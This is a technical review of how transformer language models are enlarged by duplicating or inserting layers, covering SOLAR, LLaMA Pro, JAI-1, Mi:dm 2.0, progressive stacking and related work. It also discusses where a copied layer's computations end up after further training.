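In two later models, engineers chose more carefully which layers to duplicate. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the first, built by the Korean telecommunications company KT. KT trained a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters from scratch, then extended it to 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters.

To pick the layers, KT's engineers measured the cosine similarity between each token's vector before and after every layer, and averaged it over the tokens. A value near 1 means that the layer barely changes the vector's direction. The values stabilized after layer 5 and were close to 1 from layer 7 to layer 29, so the engineers copied layers from that range. The range contains 23 layers, but the model gained only 16, and KT doesn't specify in its description which 16 it copied, so the exact position map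 is unknown.

They tested the model before growth, just after growth with no training, and after a further 100 billion tokens:

| Benchmark | 32 layers | 48 layers, untrained | 48 layers, after 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.94 | 52.05 | 62.61 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74.98 | 74.43 | 79.36 |
| KMMLU (Korean exams) | 29.36 | 29.60 | 47.67 |
| HAERAE (Korean culture and language) | 56.18 | 56.82 | 78.19 |
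| GSM8K | 14.48 | 12.89 | 49.20 |

Four of the five scores hardly changed when the model gained 16 layers. The KMMLU score is not very informative, because the base model was already not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The GSM8K score fell by 1.6 points, about a ninth of its original value. This may be because a maths solution has many steps and one mistake can make the answer wrong, though a difference this small could also be noise.

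Before the enlarged model was trained, the 16 copied layers as a group made no difference to the MMLU score, since removing them would give back the 32-layer original, which scores the same. The equal scores show that adding the copies did no harm on MMLU, but not that the copies perform their original function at their new positions. KT's way of choosing layers makes such harm unlikely, because a layer that changes the residual stream only slightly will usually do little damage when it runs twice.

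The large gains after training are even weaker evidence about where computations end up. KT used refined data with extra Korean and science material, and there is no 32-layer model trained on the same data for comparison.

### JAI-1: keeping the input familiar

The second model, JAI-1, is a Thai-language model from Jasmine Technology Solution in Thailand and Upstage. Rutherford, Karnjanaekarin and colleagues (2025), in *JAI-1*, started with Microsoft's phi-3-medium, which has 40 layers and 14 billion parameters. They first tried SOLAR's rule, joining the first 32 layers to the last 32 to make 64. Early training was markedly unstable, which they contrast with earlier experience on Llama-type models.

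The trouble may come from the architecture or from the larger jump where the two copies join. With 24 added layers, layer 32 feeds layer 9, a distance of 23 compared with SOLAR's 15. Rutherford and colleagues changed both the model family and the size of the jump, so their result doesn't show which one was responsible.

Their second attempt divided the model into ten blocks of four layers and repeated only the middle ones:

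| Base layers | Times used | Layers in the grown model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1 | 12 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 8 |
| 17–20 | 3 | 12 |
| 21–24 | 3 | 12 |
| 25–28 | 2 | 8 |
| 29–40 | 1 | 12 |

The first 12 layers keep their numbers. The last 12 move from positions 29–40 to 53–64, which keeps their distance to the output the same. The 16 base layers in between fill the remaining 40 positions. There are more seams than under SOLAR's rule, but no jump can be longer than 15 layers, the distance from layer 28 back to layer 13.

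Repeating a block still gives it unfamiliar input, so they added skip connections, extra paths that carry an earlier result forward. In slightly simplified notation, a block k computes

output = Block_k(x + α·y)

Here x is the stream arriving from the layer before, y is the latest output of block k − 1, and α is a scaling factor. The first time a block is used, α is 0, so nothing changes. When the block runs again, it also receives some of the output of the block that preceded it in phi-3-medium. Rutherford and colleagues report much more stable training with this design in internal evaluations, but they give no figures.

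Together, the changes lowered the MMLU score from 78 to 62. That is a far bigger loss than KT's, but besides duplicating layers, the engineers doubled the vocabulary to 64,000 tokens and replaced each layer's MLP with four alternatives, of which the model uses two at a time. They devoted the first phase of training to recovering the lost 16 points. Training took 1.5 trillion tokens in all, a thousand times as many as Cao and colleagues used when they failed to bring their SOLAR-style model up to the level of its base.

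### What a layer tolerates is a new number, not always a new input

Separating a layer's number from its input resolves the apparent conflict between these cases over how easily layers can be moved. In the cleanest comparison, Cao and colleagues added 16 layers to Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and measured perplexity before further training. Perplexity stayed at 7.33 when the new layers' outputs were set to zero, as in LLaMA Pro, even though many old layers now had a different number. It rose to 9.01 with SOLAR's two overlapping copies.

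The first result is guaranteed by construction, but the contrast shows that the damage comes from unfamiliar input, not from a layer's new number. JAI-1 uses skip connections to try to make the residual stream more familiar, and KT's rule selects the layers that alter the stream least.

Some models tolerate unfamiliar input better than others. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), which tested the effects of skipping, reordering and otherwise rearranging layers, found that Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, particularly when the order of its layers changed. SOLAR's builders may have been lucky in their choice of base model. With a less tolerant one, continued training would have had more to repair, and computations might have moved further.

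None of this favours the absolute-index hypothesis over the others. It shows that weights can keep working at a new position for a while, but training could still move the computation to other layers.

### The comparison that is missing

A brief search found no study that compares SOLAR with Mistral 7B layer by layer, or that makes a similar comparison for another model built from overlapping copies. The weights of SOLAR and Mistral 7B are public, so much of this work needs no training. Anyone can also rebuild the 48-layer model as it was before continued training, because this only requires copying layers. Measuring that model would provide the first control from the previous section.

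A sensible first step would be to compare the weights at positions 9 to 24 with those at positions 25 to 40, since each pair of layers started out identical. Comparing both copies with the original Mistral layer would then show which had changed more. If position 16 had stayed close to Mistral's layer 16 while position 32 had moved away from it, the later copy would be more likely to perform new computations. Weights alone might not settle the question, because *Growing to See* (2026) found that in one type of grown image model, the strongest similarities between weights faded with longer training while recurring attention patterns remained.

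A more direct test is to compare fact recall in two 32-layer models contained in SOLAR, each with its layers in the original order. One uses positions 1 to 24 and 41 to 48, which omits the second run through layers 9 to 24. The other uses positions 1 to 8 and 25 to 48, which omits the first run. Before continued training, both were identical to Mistral 7B. If one now recalls facts much better than the other, the run it includes is the one that still performs the original computation. If both fail, continued training has split that computation between the two runs or moved it elsewhere.

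Activation patching on individual facts could then show where the computation happens. For a fact that the original model processes at layer 16, the effect might peak at layer 16, layer 32 or both, which would mean that the computation had stayed with one or both copies of its original weights. A single broad peak around layer 24 would be surprising, because no copy of layer 16 was placed there.

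Cao and colleagues trained a SOLAR-style Llama 3.1 8B and the ordinary version on the same text, which avoids the problem of SOLAR's undisclosed training data. Comparing the two models layer by layer could separate the effect of adding layers from the effect of extra training. However, 1.5 billion tokens may be too little training to change where computations happen.

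## LLaMA Pro: new layers between frozen ones

*LLaMA Pro* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2024) added eight layers to LLaMA 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The new layers had no effect at first, unlike those inserted in SOLAR, which disrupted the model. *LLaMA Pro* then froze the original 32 layers, so their weights couldn't change, and trained only the new ones on code and mathematics, whereas SOLAR's training updated all 48 layers. The paper calls this method block expansion.

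LLaMA Pro adds layers to teach a model new subjects without making it lose what it already knew. Ordinary further training changes all the weights, and old abilities often get worse as new ones improve. The design also helps locate new computations, because every change in the model's behaviour must come from the eight added layers.

### How a new layer can start with no effect

Each new layer begins as a copy of the layer just before it, with two of its matrices set to zero. To see why this works, it helps to write the layer equation with those two matrices visible:

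x′ = x + A(x)·W_O

y = x′ + M(x′)·W_down

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer and y is the stream leaving it. A(x) is what the attention heads compute from x, and M(x′) is what the MLP computes before its last step. W_O and W_down are the final matrices of the attention and the MLP. If both matrices are zero, neither part adds anything to the stream, so y = x′ = x. LLaMA layers have no bias terms (constants added regardless of the input), so y equals x exactly. The 40-layer model therefore initially gives the same output as the 32-layer one on every text.

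It may seem that a matrix of zeros can't learn. But training changes a weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss L changes with that weight. For W_O, the gradient is

∂L/∂W_O = A(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x′

W_O doesn't appear in the first factor, and A(x) isn't zero, because the copied attention heads still produce output. W_O therefore starts to change at the first training step, and so does W_down, for the same reason. The layer's other matrices get no gradient at that step, since they can affect the loss only through the two zeroed matrices. They start to change once those two matrices are no longer zero.

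Shen and colleagues had earlier silenced layers in a different way, by setting the scale of the Norm step to zero, which makes the input to each part of the layer zero. The MLP in a LLaMA layer multiplies together two quantities that it computes from its input. When the input is zero, both quantities are zero, and a small change in the input leaves their product almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues show that the gradient for the MLP's Norm scale is then exactly zero, so training would never move the scale away from zero.

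### Where the old layers land

Wu and colleagues divided the 32 layers into eight groups of four and put one new layer after each group. The new layers are therefore at positions 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40. An old layer i has one new layer before it for every complete group that precedes it, so it moves to

i + ⌊(i − 1)/4⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For layer 16, that is 16 + 3 = 19.

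| Base layer | Inherited position in LLaMA Pro | Absolute index | Relative depth | Output-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 16 | 19 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 25 | 31 | 25 | 31.25 | 33 |
| 32 | 39 | 32 | 40 | 40 |

Every old layer is at most one layer earlier than its relative-depth position. The engineers chose that spacing and then froze the old layers' weights, so their positions are not evidence for the relative-depth hypothesis.

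If computations kept their relative depth, a fact that the base model recalls at layer 16 would be recalled at layer 20 of the expanded model. Layer 20 is a new layer that began as a copy of layer 16. It could in principle take over the recall, but the frozen original still adds the fact to the residual stream, so adding it again would probably lower the loss very little.

The layers at positions 1 to 4 can't change, because they keep their original weights and receive the original input, as the first new layer comes after them. From position 6 onwards, the old layers keep their weights but receive a stream that new layers may have altered. Experiments need to test which new layers perform the new computation, and whether the old layers still have their old effects when their input changes.

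LLaMA Pro is convenient for both tests because removing its eight new layers restores LLaMA 2 7B exactly, no matter how long those layers were trained. This isn't true of LLaMA Pro - Instruct, the instruction-following version, because Wu and colleagues unfroze all the layers to make it.

### What it learned and what it kept

The training data was about 80 billion tokens of Python code, scientific papers, and mathematical web pages and code. Training took 16 GPUs about a week. The table compares the resulting model with the base model and with Code Llama 7B, which Meta made by training all the weights of the same base model on 500 billion tokens.

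| Benchmark | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA Pro | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python problems) | 13.05 | 28.66 | 33.50 |
| MBPP (simpler Python problems) | 20.09 | 33.20 | 41.40 |
| GSM8K | 14.48 | 17.89 | 5.16 |
| MMLU | 46.87 | 47.88 | 31.12 |
| HellaSwag | 78.59 | 77.94 | 60.80 |

LLaMA Pro gained most of Code Llama's programming ability and lost almost none of the base model's general ability. Code Llama lost more general ability, but it also trained on about six times as much text, so freezing is not the only possible reason for the difference.

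Two other measurements support the same conclusion. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in ordinary prose, rose only from 3.39 to 3.46 on one version and from 4.13 to 4.30 on another, while perplexity on Python code fell from 9.46 to 5.25. Wu and colleagues then had LLaMA Pro answer general questions and checked how LLaMA 2 ranked each token of the answers. LLaMA 2 also ranked 92.6% of the tokens first and another 6.8% second or third.

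So the old layers still support nearly the same predictions on ordinary text. They may work well despite changes to the residual stream, or the new layers may add very little to it unless the text is code or mathematics. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the size of each new layer's output on prose and on Python would.

Freezing doesn't always protect old abilities. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues trained eight new layers on legal text, and the model scored 41.74 on MMLU, about five points below the base model. Training all 32 original layers on the same text gave a slightly lower score, 41.13. When they added layers to Mistral 7B and trained them on code and mathematics, GSM8K rose from 39.2 to 50.6 while MMLU fell from 62.7 to 60.6. The old weights were unchanged in both expanded models, so the losses must come from what the new layers add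 to the residual stream. An old computation can therefore remain in its original layer but have less effect on the answer.

### How many layers, and where

The legal experiment also varied the number of new layers. The test was to spot unfair terms in online contracts:

| New layers | Contract test | Average of five language tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.45 | 55.96 |
| 2 | 69.57 | 56.52 |
| 4 | 71.31 | 55.87 |
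| 8 | 75.11 | 56.70 |
| 16 | 75.17 | 56.35 |
| 32 | 73.93 | 56.52 |

The contract score stopped improving beyond eight added layers, although the training loss fell faster in the larger models. The new ability may need no more than eight layers, or the test may be too coarse to detect what any further layers learned.

The position of the new layers mattered more. With all eight on top of the old ones, the language average was 56.19, about the same as with regular spacing, but the contract score was only 60.98. In this arrangement the old layers run first, so they can't be disturbed by the new layers or use what those layers add. The lower contract score suggests that what the model learns about legal text is more useful when old layers can process it further.

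With all eight new layers at the bottom, the model collapsed to a language average of 29.36 and a contract score of 0.81. This model also started with exactly the base model's output, so the damage happened during training. Wu and colleagues think that new layers at the bottom disrupt the model's foundation and that the errors then spread to the layers above.

Early insertion isn't always harmful. Cao and colleagues added 16 layers to Llama 3.1 8B, each after an old layer in the lower half, and the model worked well. Its old first layer still received the token vectors directly, whereas the model that collapsed had eight trainable layers before that layer. An unsuitable learning rate could also have caused the collapse.

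### Two opposite lessons from the same observation

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) later asked, in *Llama SLayer 8B*, whether spacing new layers regularly wastes some of them. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and separately inserted one extra working layer at each depth. Both changes did more harm in the first half of the model, where layers also tended to change the direction of the residual stream more. They concluded that the early layers matter most and that new knowledge should be added there.

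In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) also bypassed one layer at a time and measured how much the loss rose on a broad set of English and Chinese texts. In the Qwen 3 models, they too found that the early layers mattered most, with importance falling gradually towards the output. But they drew the opposite lesson, that new knowledge should be kept away from those layers. Their method copies the least important layers and, as in LLaMA Pro, zeroes the copies' output matrices.

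Neither conclusion follows from the observation alone. If removing a layer greatly harms the model, that layer is important to what the model already does, but a new layer beside it may or may not learn well. We have to judge that from the training results.

Chen and colleagues compared arrangements of eight new layers in Llama 2 7B, training only the new layers on 5 billion tokens of mathematics and code. In the table, the position of base layer 16 follows from each arrangement, and the language column is the mean of their five language scores:

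| Where the new layers go | Position of base layer 16 | Language tests | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new layers (base model) | 16 | 58.3 | 13.12 | 12.83 |
| Second half | 16 | 57.2 | 14.72 | 16.68 |
| Regular spacing, as in LLaMA Pro | 19 | 56.8 | 14.73 | 18.08 |
| Throughout, but densest in the middle | 20 | 57.6 | 15.54 | 18.69 |
| First half | 23 | 57.2 | 15.96 | 19.50 |

The first half was best for mathematics and code, as Chen and colleagues expected, but the arrangement that was densest in the middle had a higher average over all seven tests, 46.05 against 45.89. The differences are small. The gap between the first and second halves on HumanEval is about five of its 164 problems, and no spread across repeated runs is reported.

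LLaMA Pro also reports training the original model with AdaLoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to existing layers and makes them larger where they seem most useful. AdaLoRA gave most of the capacity to early layers. This is better evidence that mathematics and code call for changes in early layers, because the training method itself determined where the capacity went, although it did so based on what reduced the loss within a short run.

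The final Llama SLayer has 38 layers. Chen and colleagues added eight layers in the first half, shortened the end of the model by two, and retrained the last layer. After 30 billion tokens, its average score was 47.39, compared with 46.62 for a LLaMA Pro that they trained on the same data. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the effect of where the layers were added.

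ADEPT's results have a similar problem. The smallest Qwen 3 model that Zhang and colleagues used, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 57.62 on GSM8K before training, 60.03 with LLaMA Pro's method and 70.51 with ADEPT. But ADEPT also gives different parts of each new layer different learning rates, with lower ones for the parts that matter most to general ability.

An experiment with medical text tested the choice of layers separately from the varied learning rates. With ordinary learning rates, the chosen layers did better than regular spacing on two of five tests in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and worse on three. On MedQA, an exam in English, the chosen layers scored 49.23 and regular spacing 50.43. Adding the varied learning rates raised the score for the chosen layers to 50.75. In Llama 3 8B, the chosen layers beat regular spacing by more than three points on both Chinese medical tests.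 Choosing the depth therefore helped in Llama 3 8B but had no consistent effect in the smaller model.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how a layer responded to 500 medical and 500 general texts. In the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the least important layer's responses to the two kinds of text overlapped heavily. In the expanded model, the new copy's responses were clearly separate. Some of the new processing therefore happens in the added layer, although the choice of layers had already limited where it could happen.

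### The same old layer at four positions

Yang and colleagues' method, LESA, uses a small neural network to predict the weights of a new layer from the layers on either side. The network is trained on sets of three consecutive layers in the existing model, predicting the middle one from the outer two. Yang and colleagues used LESA to insert 16 layers into Llama 3 8B, one in each gap between layers 15 and 31, and then trained only the new layers. Old layer 16 moves to position 17, while the three hypotheses predict positions 16, 24 and 32.

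LESA puts its new layers late in the model because earlier work had found models less sensitive to changes near the output. Before any training, perplexity was 6.35 with the new layers between layers 15 and 31, and 57.32 with them between layers 1 and 17. LESA's new layers are active from the start, so these figures measure how well the model tolerates untrained layers at each position, not how well new layers learn there.

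In the 6,000-step comparison where LESA beat SOLAR's rule, LLaMA Pro's method averaged 62.67, 1.6 points below LESA. The two methods place the new layers in different positions and give them different initial weights, so either difference could explain the gap.

Cao and colleagues separated the effect of a new layer's position from that of its initial weights. Their own method, OT-DUS, builds each new layer from its two neighbours. Simple averaging would mix unrelated neurons, so OT-DUS first pairs neurons with similar weights using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items with the smallest total difference between pairs. It then averages the matched layers and sets the new layer's output matrices to zero.

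The matching made little difference in the larger model. With 16 new layers in Llama 3.1 8B, OT-DUS averaged 68.84 on seven benchmarks, LESA 68.75, and plain copies with zeroed outputs 68.82. Even random weights with zeroed outputs reached 68.43. What a new layer learns apparently depends little on the layer it was copied from, so we shouldn't assume that a copy of layer 16 will end up computing something similar to layer 16.

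They then kept the OT-DUS method fixed and changed only the places where the new layers went. The old layers stayed frozen. The position of base layer 16 again follows from the arrangement:

| Where the 16 new layers go | Position of base layer 16 | Average score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 16 | 68.84 | 12 h 52 min |
| Middle half | 23 | 68.28 | 13 h 53 min |
| Top and bottom quarters | 24 | 68.44 | 14 h 46 min |
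| Bottom half | 31 | 68.39 | 14 h 56 min |

For this layer, the first arrangement matches the absolute-index prediction, the third matches the relative-depth prediction, and the last is one layer short of the output-anchored prediction. All four models have 48 layers and were trained on the same text, and their scores differ by less than 0.6 points.

If a computation could work only at one layer number, one fraction of the depth or one distance from the output, some of these models should have done much worse. Again, changing a computation's layer number did little harm by itself. But the old weights stayed frozen, so the result doesn't show where training would otherwise have moved the computations.

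Cao and colleagues report that new layers work best in the top half of the model, by a margin larger than the variation across three random seeds. But Chen and colleagues found that the top half was the worst place to add layers for mathematics and code. The two groups used different base models, training texts, benchmarks and numbers of layers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and there may be no single best depth for new layers.

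### A good place to train is not necessarily where a computation belongs

If one arrangement scores higher, new layers at that depth, with that amount of training, helped more on those tests. This may be because layers at that depth are easier to train rather than because the new computation belongs there.

Putting all the new layers in the top half of the model shortens training but doesn't make the layers any better at their task. To train a layer, the computer has to work backwards from the output to that layer, so if there are no new layers in the bottom half, it can stop halfway.

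A new layer's depth can also affect how much it learns from the same number of tokens. A layer near the input influences the prediction through many frozen layers that never learned to use its output. Small changes to it can have large, unhelpful effects in later layers, so it may need a lower learning rate or more training. Changes to a layer near the output affect the prediction more directly. A short experiment could therefore favour late layers even if early ones would eventually do as well.

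Some of the evidence fits this explanation. LESA's loss levelled off after about 2,000 steps, and LLaMA Pro's reached a similar level after about 5,000, though LESA still finished slightly ahead. Stopping earlier would have exaggerated the difference between them. In the medical experiment with the smaller Qwen 3 model, changing the learning rates had a more consistent effect than changing which layers were copied.

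A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each arrangement and train until the scores stopped improving. If the differences disappeared, they came from how easily each arrangement trains. If they remained, the depth of the new layers would itself matter, perhaps because the new computation depends on what certain old layers have already added to the residual stream.

One can also locate the new computation directly by skipping each new layer in turn and measuring how much more performance drops on Python than on ordinary prose. The three hypotheses don't apply in their usual form, because a new ability has no original layer in the base model. But comparing two 40-layer models with differently spaced new layers can show whether the computation's location depends on depth or on the neighbouring layers. Suppose that in a model with regular spacing, the effect on Python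 peaks at layer 20, which comes right after old layer 16. In a model with all eight new layers in the first half, the new layer after old layer 16 is layer 24. If the effect peaks there, the location depends on what the old layers before it have done. If it peaks at layer 18 or 21, the new layers closest to position 20, depth matters more.

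## Progressive stacking: copying layers while the model is still being trained

Progressive stacking adds layers partway through pretraining, whereas SOLAR and LLaMA Pro added them to finished models. A shallow model trains faster than a deep one, so engineers train a shallow model first, copy its layers to make a deeper one, and continue training. The aim is to reach a chosen depth with less compute.

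Because the layers are copied before training ends, the shallow model has learned only part of what the final model will learn. The three hypotheses still apply to that part, but anything learned after growth has no earlier location to compare with.

### Doubling BERT

BERT is a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. In *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking*, Gong, He and colleagues (2019) trained a 12-layer version and plotted how strongly its attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) attended to each token of a randomly chosen sentence. Most heads attended to neighbouring words, a special token at the start, or both. Many heads in layers 8, 10 and 12 looked very similar to heads in layers 2, 4 and 6.

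They inferred that layers at different depths perform partly the same computations, so a trained layer should be a good starting point for a layer higher up. The attention plots are weak evidence for this because they show which words a head attends to but not what information it takes from them. Two heads that both attend to the previous word may take quite different information from it.

Progressive stacking doubles an n-layer model by copying each layer i, so that layers i and i + n of the new model both start with its weights. In the experiment, a 3-layer model was trained for 50,000 steps, doubled and trained for 70,000 more, then doubled again to 12 layers and trained for another 280,000. This took 338 hours, compared with 441 for an ordinary 12-layer model trained for the same total of 400,000 steps. The two models reached a similar loss, and the stacked one averaged 78.4 on the GLUE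 language tests, against 77.4 for the ordinary one.

Gong and colleagues also compared attention before and after growth. They chose six heads at random from the trained 6-layer model and plotted their attention on one sentence. They did the same for the copies of these heads in the top half of the 12-layer model, just after doubling and again 70,000 steps later. Just after doubling, the patterns were broadly similar, although some heads had lost their original patterns. After the 70,000 steps, some heads had regained their old patterns and others had developed new ones.

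A head that loses its pattern and then regains it in the same place is what we would expect if computations stay with their weights. But the upper copy of layer i sits at layer i + 6, the same distance from the output as the original layer, so we would expect the same result if computations keep their distance from the output. The comparison is also visual, covers only six heads on one sentence, and leaves out the lower copies, which could have kept the original computation too.

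### Where each rule puts the copies

Later work uses three main ways of placing copied layers. (Middle stacking, which inserts them at the centre of the model, is a fourth.) The table shows each one applied to a 6-layer model:

| Growth rule | Order of base layers in the grown model | Inherited position of layer i | Hypothesis matched before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole stack | 1 2 3 4 5 6 1 2 3 4 5 6 | i and i + 6 | Absolute index (lower copy) and output-anchored (upper copy) |
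| Copy the last three layers onto the top | 1 2 3 4 5 6 4 5 6 | i, and also i + 3 for layers 4 to 6 | Absolute index, and also output-anchored for layers 4 to 6 |
| Copy each layer beside itself | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 6 6 | 2i − 1 and 2i | Relative depth (second copy) |

If the grown model contains g copies of the whole n-layer stack, base layer i appears at layers i, i + n, i + 2n and so on up to i + (g − 1)n. As in SOLAR, the lowest copy matches the absolute-index prediction and the highest matches the output-anchored one. With more than two copies, a copy in between can also match the relative-depth prediction. When a 6-layer model grows to 24 layers, for example, base layer 2 appears at layers 2, 8, 14 and 20. The absolute-index hypothesis predicts layer 2, relative depth predicts layer 8, and the output-anchored hypothesis predicts layer 20, so a peak at any of those layers could mean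 that the computation stayed with its weights.

Copying the last B layers onto the top leaves every old layer at its index i and adds a copy of each of the last B layers at i + B. Only layer n, the old top layer, has a copy at exactly its original relative depth, because that copy is the new top layer.

Interleaving copies each layer beside itself, so the copies of layer i occupy positions g(i − 1) + 1 through gi. The last copy is exactly at the relative-depth position. Only layer 1 has a copy where the absolute-index hypothesis predicts, and only layer n has one where the output-anchored hypothesis predicts.

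After the model grows, the copies train as separate layers, even if engineers also copy the optimiser's running averages, as in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026).

### Stacking a small model four times

Du, Luo and colleagues tested growth on models more like current ones in *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024). They trained a model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, expanded it to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on another 97.5 billion tokens. They compared four ways to set the new weights and used each to make the model either deeper or wider.

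Speed-up here is the extra compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. Copying the whole stack gave the largest speed-up, 49.1%. Learning a mapping from the old weights to the new ones gave 48.6%, and copying layers with their output matrices set to zero, as LLaMA Pro does, gave 46.6%. Adding randomly initialized layers made training slower than starting from scratch, and so did all four ways of widening the model.

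Their largest test began with an 8-layer model trained on 10 billion tokens. They stacked four copies of it to make a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, which needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a conventionally trained model of the same size reached after 300 billion. They report this as a 54.6% speed-up, or about 35% fewer tokens.

They also varied when to grow the model. Stacking an untrained model gave about the same results as ordinary training, while stacking one trained on just 1 billion tokens gave a clear benefit. So the gain comes from what the layers have learned, not from repeating weights. Each compute budget had a best time to grow the model, and training the small model past that point wasted compute. Gong and colleagues had found a similar limit in BERT.

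The best growth factor was between 2 and 4, and Du and colleagues recommend 4. For the 3-billion-parameter model, even a 2-layer base stacked 16 times beat ordinary training, but a single layer stacked 32 times didn't. A one-layer model has no division of work between layers to copy. All 32 layers of the grown model start out the same, so their separate roles must develop entirely during further training.

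### It matters which layers repeat

A further experiment tells us more about location. Du and colleagues made 24-layer models from a 6-layer one by repeating different parts of it, and sorted the results into three groups by training loss. Four of the arrangements broke the same number of junctions between neighbouring layers, keeping 17 of 23, yet they ended up in different groups:

| Order of base layers | Result |
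|---|---|
| 1–2, then 3–5 seven times, then 6 | Best group |
| 1–3, then 4–6 seven times | Best group |
| 1, then 2–4 seven times, then 5–6 | Middle group |
| 1–3 seven times, then 4–6 | Worst, below ordinary training |

Comparing the second and fourth arrangements shows that repeating the early layers was much worse than repeating the late ones. In the second, layers 1 to 3 keep their original positions and copies of layers 4 to 6 fill everything above them. In the fourth, copies of layers 1 to 3 fill the first 21 positions and layers 4 to 6 keep their original distance from the output.

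This result is consistent with early layers doing a fixed amount of preparation that doesn't need repeating. Wolfram and Schein's comparison of separately trained models, where early layers matched almost one to one, suggested the same. The stacking result also suggests that training is slow to change what surplus copies do. If training could easily turn a copy of layer 2 into a useful layer 14, the worst arrangement should have caught up, but it did worse than a model that started with random weights. But the experiment measured only loss and benchmark scores, so it doesn't show where the early computations ended up.

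### Whole copies or interleaved ones?

Du and colleagues also compared whole-stack copying with interleaving, growing an 8-layer model to 24 layers. The two did equally well at first, but interleaving fell behind as training continued. They think interleaving did worse because it breaks more junctions. Whole-stack copying kept 21 of the 23 junctions, and interleaving kept 7.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints*, found the opposite in mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token. They trained a 20-layer model with 3 billion parameters for 24,000 steps, then doubled its depth in both ways. Just after growth, the whole-stack model averaged 39.5 on their benchmarks and the interleaved one 39.4. After 14,000 more steps, the whole-stack model averaged 43.7 and the interleaved one 46.0. Interleaving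 also did better in a 17-billion-parameter model.

Wang and colleagues chose interleaving because of how weight norms, which summarise the size of a layer's weights, varied with depth. In their own models and several open ones, the norms were small and uneven in the first layers, rose gradually through the middle, and dipped slightly at the end. Interleaving stretches this profile over the new depth, while whole-stack copying makes it start again halfway up. They hypothesise that the profile reflects the different roles of layers at different depths, and that whole-stack copying disrupts those roles.

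A simpler explanation may be that the residual stream tends to grow as more layers add to it, so a late layer needs larger outputs to have the same influence. At position 21, the weights of layer 1 might then produce outputs that are too small, whatever they compute. In that case, the norms would show that a layer's scale depends on its depth, but not that its computation does. Wang and colleagues also don't report how the norms of the two grown models changed during continued training, so it is unclear whether the whole-stack model recovered the usual profile.

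The two groups may disagree because they grew their models at different points in training. Du and colleagues' base model had been trained on 10 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues' had been trained on about 100 billion, judging by their batch size and sequence length, so its layers had more time to specialise. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, and it is plausible. The order of the layers matters little while they are still similar, but once they have specialised, a second copy of layer 1 is out of place in the middle of the model. However, the experiments also differed in architecture, depth and growth factor. Growing one model by both rules at several points in its training would show whether timing explains the disagreement.

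If specialisation is the reason, then the longer the base model has trained, the better relative depth predicts where a layer is useful. This would support the relative-depth hypothesis only indirectly, because nobody checked whether the interleaved layers' computations stayed where they started.

### Thirty ways to grow BERT from 12 layers to 16

Many growth rules aim to leave the model's output unchanged when layers are added, on the assumption that a model whose performance doesn't drop at that point will end up better. Karp, Saunshi and colleagues tested this assumption in *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024). They trained a 12-layer BERT for 500,000 steps, grew it to 16 layers in 30 ways, and trained each version for another 100,000 steps on the same data in the same order.

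Each method expanded a run of four neighbouring layers into eight. The methods differed in which of five places the run began, whether the new layers were inserted singly, in pairs or as a block of four, and whether they started as copies or with random weights. Base layer 6 stays at position 6 if the run is layers 9 to 12, but moves to position 10 if the run is layers 1 to 4.

Models with a lower loss just after growth tended to finish with a slightly higher loss (correlation −0.51). The rule with the lowest initial loss, which put a block of random layers on top, had a final loss of 1.7875. Copying the last four layers onto the top gave 1.7747, and the best rule reached 1.7461. The loss after 5,000 steps predicted the final loss much better than the initial loss did, with a correlation of 0.98.

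Half of the 30 methods used randomly initialized layers, which may explain part of the negative correlation. Such layers hardly disturb the model at first when placed near the output, but they start with nothing learned. Karp and colleagues ran each method only once, but they repeated the comparison on a 12-layer text-generating model with 1.1 billion parameters. There too, the rule with the lowest initial loss ended with a loss of 2.1398, well above the best rule's 2.1254.

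Preserving the old computation doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. In Du and colleagues' comparison, copied layers with zeroed outputs preserved it exactly and trained nearly as fast as ordinary copies. But models that start with the same output can finish with different losses, and a model disrupted by the added layers can overtake one that wasn't.

Training can also move computations to other layers, even after a growth step that preserves the output. Karp and colleagues' results suggest measuring their location again after a few thousand training steps, because the ranking of the 30 methods was nearly final by then. Any later moves had little effect on which method did best.

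### Faster training is not a location

Most of these experiments measured efficiency, so, as with LLaMA Pro, they don't show which layer performs a given computation. The best and worst of Karp and colleagues' 30 models differed in loss by only about 0.05, although their old layers were in quite different places.

Gong and colleagues' plots are the only results here that track particular components as layers are added, and they cover six heads. The weight norms show a trend across layers but not what any layer computes.

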